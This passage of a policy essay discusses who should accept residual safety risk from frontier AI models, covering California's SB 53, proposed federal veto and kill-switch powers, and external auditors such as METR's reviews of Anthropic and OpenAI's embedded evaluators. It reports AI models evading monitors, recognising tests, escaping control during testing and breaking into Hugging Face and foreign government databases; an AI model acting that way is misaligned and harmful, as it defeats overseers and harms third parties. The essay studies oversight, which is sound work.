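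The Midas Project has the better argument, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments that its framework calls for. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have reported the results. If it did not, it is hard to see how it followed its own step for accepting residual risk. OpenAI could respond that it promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its framework describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It could also argue that, under the framework, it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept residual risk, which could happen in private.

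A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI had itself reported that Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when testers told it to. If Astra's tier had been published, readers could have criticised the judgement about whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably".

The possible penalty is small. If a court treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3m. Under the EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue, a company with a hypothetical revenue of $30bn could owe $900m, 300 times as much.

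California has since acted against OpenAI, but over the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued it on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the suit may never settle whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers.

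The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet. But if the state has to sue to get a list of incidents, its power to demand documents will seldom produce them in time to inform a decision about a release that is weeks away. A British nuclear licensee, by contrast, has to send its safety committee's records to its regulator without a subpoena.

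### Permission or a power to block?

Proposals for stronger powers differ over what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot put a model on the market until an agency approves it, so missing evidence can delay or prevent its release. If the agency can only block models, a model goes ahead unless someone objects in time, and the public bears the risk of any missing evidence.

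The Senate talks have concentrated on giving the government power to block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text by mid-September. Two months later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

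Other proposals would let the government act only in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a plan to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology firms would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable. For assurance deficits, the bigger problem is the limit to imminent risks. An official with serious doubts about a model's safety could do nothing until they could show that a catastrophe was imminent, and by then there would be little doubt left to accept.

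Even as emergency powers, these plans leave many questions unanswered. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

Two proposals come closer to licensing. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model law that would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a powerful system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. According to the act, no federal law now requires even a risk evaluation before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies define hazard levels for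 AI and the safeguards each level needs, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check those safeguards.

Under the second plan, developers could no longer write the criteria for accepting their own risks, but someone would still have to decide which level a model belongs to. Unlike a bottle of virus, which stays equally dangerous, a model can become more capable when its user connects it to new tools.

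### Do officials know enough, and can they keep up?

The most common objection is that governments lack the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It says the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". An agency that had to approve models next month would have little to measure them against.

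The immaturity of current assessment methods is a good reason not to trust an official certificate of safety, but it doesn't favour leaving the decision with the developer, because a chief executive who accepts a risk today relies on the same methods. A body with a veto also doesn't need to know as much as the developer. It mostly needs someone to tell it the unfavourable facts, as the FAA needed with the 737 MAX, and CAISI's access to unreleased models shows that developers can share a good deal when they want to.

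Speed is a harder problem. The three model releases in the Midas Project's complaint came within about three months, whereas President Trump's target for deciding on a new nuclear reactor is 18 months. An agency that took that long would be reviewing models that were no longer in use.

A review of a few weeks might still be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model three months early earned its developer £0.8bn and added a 0.1% chance of £1tn of harm, an expected loss of £1bn. A one-month review would cost the developer about £0.27bn, so it would be worthwhile if it removed more than 27% of that expected harm. If the chance of disaster were 0.01%, the expected harm would be only £0.1bn, and even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. Both calculations leave out what customers lose by waiting. An agency should therefore review only the models that could do the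 most damage, and let developers release small updates after notifying it. It should choose which models to review by their worst plausible outcome, as British nuclear licensees do, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

### Pressure from companies and politicians

Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry, but Fortune (2026) discussed whether tighter rules might also protect it from competitors. A hypothetical £50m compliance cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns £50bn a year and half of revenue for one that earns £100m.

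Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, as California largely does by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. Staff who move between government and AI developers are a harder problem. Paul Christiano, previously head of AI safety at the body that became CAISI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Few people can judge these models, so an agency that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would be independent but would lack the expertise to be of much use.

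Politicians can apply pressure too. China comes closest to requiring prior approval, since companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and the official review covers political content as well as safety. A Western licensing agency could face similar but milder political demands, such as to delay a model because a president was annoyed with its maker. Fixed terms for officials, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would help protect against this. The Senate draft includes a right of appeal, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than the model stays on the market.

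The conflict is sharpest when the government is also a customer. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Three months later, another department issued the export directive. Nothing shows that the two decisions were connected, but a developer has reason to wonder, and may concede more as a supplier in the hope of easier treatment when it applies for approval. Conversely, a government in a hurry to use a model may overlook doubts about it.

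The United States dealt with a similar conflict in 1975 by separating nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The equivalent for AI would be an agency outside both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. This would reduce the conflict, but the same president would still appoint the agency's leaders.

### Would developers move abroad?

A country with strict rules might drive developers away and lose its influence over them. The EU addresses this by applying the AI Act to any model placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. To avoid the Act, a company would have to give up a market of about 450 million people, because moving its headquarters wouldn't be enough.

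This works less well for harm during development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and a developer could run such tests in a country where it sells nothing. Moving abroad is hard, though, because the largest data centres take years to build and need huge amounts of electricity, and many of the engineers would not want to go. A threat to move is more credible between American states. California can't stop a developer from training its models in Texas, which is one reason to prefer a federal law.

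Congress might also weaken state protections. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would restrict such laws for three years while adding federal rules on transparency and incident reporting. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress fails to act, states have a political opening, and arguably a moral duty, to protect their citizens. If Congress overrode the states before its own agency was ready to act, it would remove a working safeguard, although a single national rule is simpler to follow.

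### Can an adviser also be the judge?

Safety institutes learn a lot because developers can show them weaknesses without risking a ban. If AISI or CAISI could refuse a release, developers would have a reason to show them less.

Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser hears about 80% of the gaps in a developer's evidence and persuades the developer to close half of those, or 40% of all the gaps. A judge, by contrast, can make the developer close 90% of the gaps it hears about. The judge gets more gaps closed if developers reveal more than about 44% of them, since 0.44 × 0.9 is about 0.4. How many they reveal depends on the penalty for hiding one. With a fine as small as California's, the adviser might well get more closed.

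An institute that did both jobs would also be judging its own work. If it had spent a month helping a developer design a monitoring system, its staff would find it awkward to rule the system inadequate. British nuclear regulation avoids this by keeping the licensee's safety committee purely advisory.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The FAA funds the scheme but does not run it, because pilots would report mistakes less freely to the agency that can take away their licences. AI developers could similarly get confidential advice from an institute, while a separate authority rules on their models. Developers would still have to tell the authority about every known gap that could lead to severe harm, even if they had already told the institute. Otherwise they could hide their worst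 problems from the authority by telling only the institute.

Two bodies would need two sets of experts, which would be hard to find because experts are so scarce. The two bodies could share the test results, as long as developers knew in advance which tests the authority would see.

### Accepting a risk for other countries

An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to accept a risk on behalf of its own citizens. It has no obvious right to accept one for people in other countries, who have no vote in its elections, and an AI model can do damage in countries where nobody sells it. The California complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

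The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If the £1bn expected loss in the early-release example fell evenly on everyone, Americans would bear about £0.04bn of it. A US government that counted only its own citizens would subtract that from the developer's £0.8bn gain, find a net gain of £0.76bn, and approve a release that left the world £0.2bn worse off. Even an honest, well-informed government would do this if it did what its voters elected it to do.

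Aviation deals with this by letting each country refuse an aircraft that another has certified, as several did with the 737 MAX. The EU can likewise keep a model off its market. That protects Europeans from harm by the model's European customers, but not from an agent that escapes from a test in California and breaks into a server in Lyon.

Nuclear power offers a closer comparison. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental damage across borders, a country must notify and consult its neighbours about a project that is likely to harm them significantly. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had failed to meet these duties over the Hinkley Point C power station. Britain had decided that its neighbours need not have a say because, in its own judgement, significant harm to them was unlikely. Consultation would have let the neighbours question the evidence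 but not veto the project.

AI has no such treaty. Altman called in September 2026 for government help in negotiating a slowdown agreement with China, but even that agreement would leave out most of the countries at risk. A duty to notify would be a more modest start. Before a government allowed the release of a model that could cause severe harm abroad, it would have to send other governments the list of known deficits and answer their questions. Some details would have to stay secret, because a description of how to get past a model's safeguards would also help attackers. The developer's home country would still make the decision, but its officials could no longer accept the risk on other countries' behalf without telling them.

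## Should external auditors decide?

A private firm could judge a developer's evidence without having built the model and without answering to politicians. Outside organisations already do part of this work for frontier AI. Evaluators test models, reviewers judge developers' written arguments about the models' risks, and auditors check developers against a standard and certify those that pass.

Outside evaluators are well established. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the results (METR, 2026). Public institutes such as AISI run similar tests. METR also acts as a reviewer, notably for Anthropic.

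Frontier AI has very few auditors. Accredited firms certify developers against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But that certificate covers how a company runs its processes, like the one ORR gives a train operator. Nobody can certify that a frontier model is safe, because there is no agreed standard for that.

Developers and assessors also differ about what an assessment is for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as those that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, which leaves little room for finding a claim false. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors try to verify or falsify each claim. It also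 warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues from evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports serve much the same purpose as a safety case, and METR has repeatedly disagreed with parts of them.

| METR's review | Subject | Main objection |
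|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A model might reason in a misaligned way "instinctually", without the tests revealing it |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The model may have recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken the results |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | The report's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Anthropic may already have crossed its own warning threshold |

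METR (2025) still agreed in the first review that the risk was low, and recommended more tests and better incident tracking. The objection in METR's March review (2026) is harder to settle, because more tests of the same kind would not help if the model can recognise them.

The May review is the most useful for deciding what a reviewer should do about an assurance deficit. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the danger of AI speeding up research well before it could do all of it. On the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including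 the results of METR's own tests.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it also reviewed the planned changes. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response and how little those changes resolved.

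METR used its own test results to close the gap, so it did more than review somebody else's work. Ignoring good evidence would have been unreasonable, but a later review of the same question would partly be a review of METR's work.

The November dispute was about the size of the speed-up from AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet Anthropic's threshold, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in its public August report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private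 version.

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. At 40 hours a week, that is 1,100 hours, or 22 times the 50 hours that five part-time directors might spend on a release. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it.

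With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is no guide to the danger, yet it determines whether a company has crossed its own threshold. The American military's risk matrix has the same weakness. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has crossed it. In the same week, a filing for Anthropic's share sale said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording is less reassuring than August's, but the timing doesn't show that METR prompted the change.

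Readers cannot easily judge who is right. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions. Under older terms, Anthropic could veto a review entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they kept their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who knows the client can suppress the review has a reason to soften criticism.

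### Inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

| Organisation | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
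| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks there, starting in early December.

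The agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

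The restriction on conversations is the most damaging. If an assessor doesn't know to ask for a document, nobody at OpenAI needs to hide it. An employee with a worry is the person most likely to mention the document, but she is less likely to do so if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An assessor can still do honest work within that scope, as long as nobody later describes it as an assessment of the company.

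Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the pilot's terms. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

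Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It also has protocols on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. But conflicts can arise without a fee or a new job. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it, even if the assessor has already refused once.

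OpenAI can ask for redactions before publication, but it cannot demand one from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which reportedly worry many of OpenAI's own staff most. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a disagreement about whether the evidence is good enough.

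### Can a finding stop anything?

The published terms give no assessor the power to stop a training run or a release. An assessor can embarrass OpenAI, but often only after the decision. OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, so a four-month assessment could easily finish too late to affect a decision like that.

One promising route is through the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and will receive Transluce's complete findings, including those about internal models. The arrangement would be stronger if the committee chose the questions and approved the assessors, instead of leaving both to the management whose claims the assessors are checking.

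According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so.

### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they continuously verify its claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The institute recommended the lowest level as a starting point and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

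These levels measure how thoroughly somebody has inspected the model, separately from how dangerous it seems. An executive who sees "low risk" and "lowest level of assurance" on the same page would know that the risk rating depends on a fairly shallow inspection. The American military loses that information when it records unfinished software analysis as high risk. But the levels don't determine how much assurance is enough for a given model, so somebody would still have to accept what the auditors left unexamined.

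Other proposals would give a private certificate legal effect. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. In the original version, developers could have used a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill stalled. Fathom, a non-profit that supports the idea, now calls such bodies independent verification organisations. The state would license them and could withdraw their licences, and each developer would choose and pay one.

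Supporters plausibly argue that private bodies could hire scarce experts more easily than a government can and update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. But the developer would be the customer, and a customer who wants legal protection quickly will tend to prefer the least demanding verifier. The attorney general would have to notice this and act, so the state would still need some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare it from hiring.

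The legal defence makes the problem worse because an injured person could not easily recover damages from a certified developer, and the verifier might owe that person nothing either. In that case, no one would be held responsible for harm from a danger that the missing evidence would have revealed.

### Who owns the doubt after the auditor signs?

If the law also lets the auditor accept the remaining deficits, the auditor has a stake in having been right. New evidence might embarrass the auditor, who is also the person best placed to judge it.

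Some invented figures show how this could affect even an honest firm. An auditor loses £19m if it misses a real fault and £1m if it raises a false alarm. A newcomer should raise the alarm once the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, because 0.05 × £19m equals 0.95 × £1m. An auditor who has already accepted the doubt loses a further £4m in reputation by reopening the question, whether or not there is a fault. It would wait until the chance reached 25%:

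0.25 × £19m = £4m + 0.75 × £1m = £4.75m.

Between 5% and 25%, a newcomer would speak up but the auditor would not. This can happen without anyone lying, because the auditor only has to find the new evidence a little less convincing than the newcomer would.

The 737 MAX gives this argument some support. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it later than China, the European Union and Canada did. But the European and Canadian authorities had also approved the aircraft, so prior approval cannot fully explain why the FAA acted later.

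A serious argument for letting auditors decide is that they will study a deficit more carefully before signing if they must answer for it. An auditor who only advises can write a hasty report and blame the client. QinetiQ signed for the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it, and might have read them if its responsibility had been clearer. So accepting the deficit may improve the auditor's first judgement but make later ones worse. That could be a worthwhile trade-off for a bridge. Later judgements matter more for frontier AI, because a new tool or a newly discovered weakness can undermine a safety case within weeks.

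### What accountants do

Financial audit deals with the difficulty by leaving the client responsible for its accounts. American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so the private auditor's opinion has legal effect. But the company prepares the accounts, and its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify them. The auditor states whether the accounts are fairly presented. It may not keep the client's books or make management decisions for the client, because it would then be auditing its own work.

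An AI auditor could work the same way. It would report whether the evidence supports each claim in the safety case and list the deficits it found, and the developer's chief executive would decide whether to accept them. METR's reviews already look much like this, but they have no legal effect.

The separation does not remove the conflict of interest that fees create. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and $27m for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, required the lead partner to change every five years, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

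Even so, the board's inspectors judged in 2023 that auditors had issued opinions without enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected, and in 39% the following year. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the figures overstate the problem across the profession, and they don't mean that the accounts were false. But they are a reason to doubt that a mature profession with strict rules would settle the question of authority.

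Better evidence about payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with auditors who checked factories for pollution. Normally the factory chose and paid its auditor, as a European railway company does with its safety assessor. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

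The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also much easier than rechecking an argument about whether a model might hide its abilities. Still, few auditing reforms have such good evidence, and most proposals for AI verifiers let the developer choose and pay the verifier.

### What ship surveyors do

Classification societies, which are private organisations paid by shipowners, come closer to accepting deficits. They write technical rules for ships and inspect the ships. Insurers normally require a ship to be "in class", and many governments let the societies issue the safety certificates that international law requires.

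A surveyor who finds a defect can let the ship keep its class on condition that the owner repairs the defect by a certain date. The condition goes on the ship's record, where a later surveyor or insurer can see it. Recording an open deficit this way is better than issuing a certificate marked only "pass", but it puts the surveyor in a difficult position when the owner is in a hurry.

In 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* anchored off Puerto Rico with cracks in its hull. A surveyor from its classification society called for permanent repairs, but agreed to temporary welding after the owner objected to the cost. The welds cracked soon after the ship sailed, and within about a week it sank with cargo worth about $6m. The shipowner's liability was limited to a small part of that, so the cargo's owners sued the society. In 1995 the House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care,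 partly because the threat of such claims might make societies too defensive.

The surveyor had accepted a doubt on behalf of people who had no say and whom the society did not have to compensate. French courts, by contrast, held the Italian society RINA responsible, along with others, for the pollution from the *Erika*, a tanker it had certified that broke up off Brittany in 1999. France's highest court upheld the ruling in 2012. The *Erika* had moved to RINA from another society the year before it broke up.

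Shipowners who can change surveyor can look for a more lenient one. The main classification societies now reduce this risk by refusing to take on a ship from another member of their association until its owner has dealt with any overdue conditions. A state that licenses AI verifiers could copy this rule and require each new verifier to obtain its predecessor's full list of open deficits, so that a developer could not escape a deficit by changing firms.

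Rotating auditors regularly would also reduce the problem of ownership, since a new firm has no earlier sign-off to defend. Changing firms every five years would be far too slow for AI, but a different firm could review each major model. That firm would start with less knowledge, and there are few to choose from. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on testing methods for preventing covert misbehaviour, and METR has reviewed several Anthropic reports.

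External auditors would be easier to fund than to recruit. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with a hypothetical £30bn of revenue would raise £30m a year, enough to pay 100 assessors £300,000 each. That is 40 times the staff METR had at Anthropic. A public body could hold the fund and assign the work, as in Gujarat. It would take longer to find 100 people who understand these models, don't own shares in the companies and don't hope to work for them.
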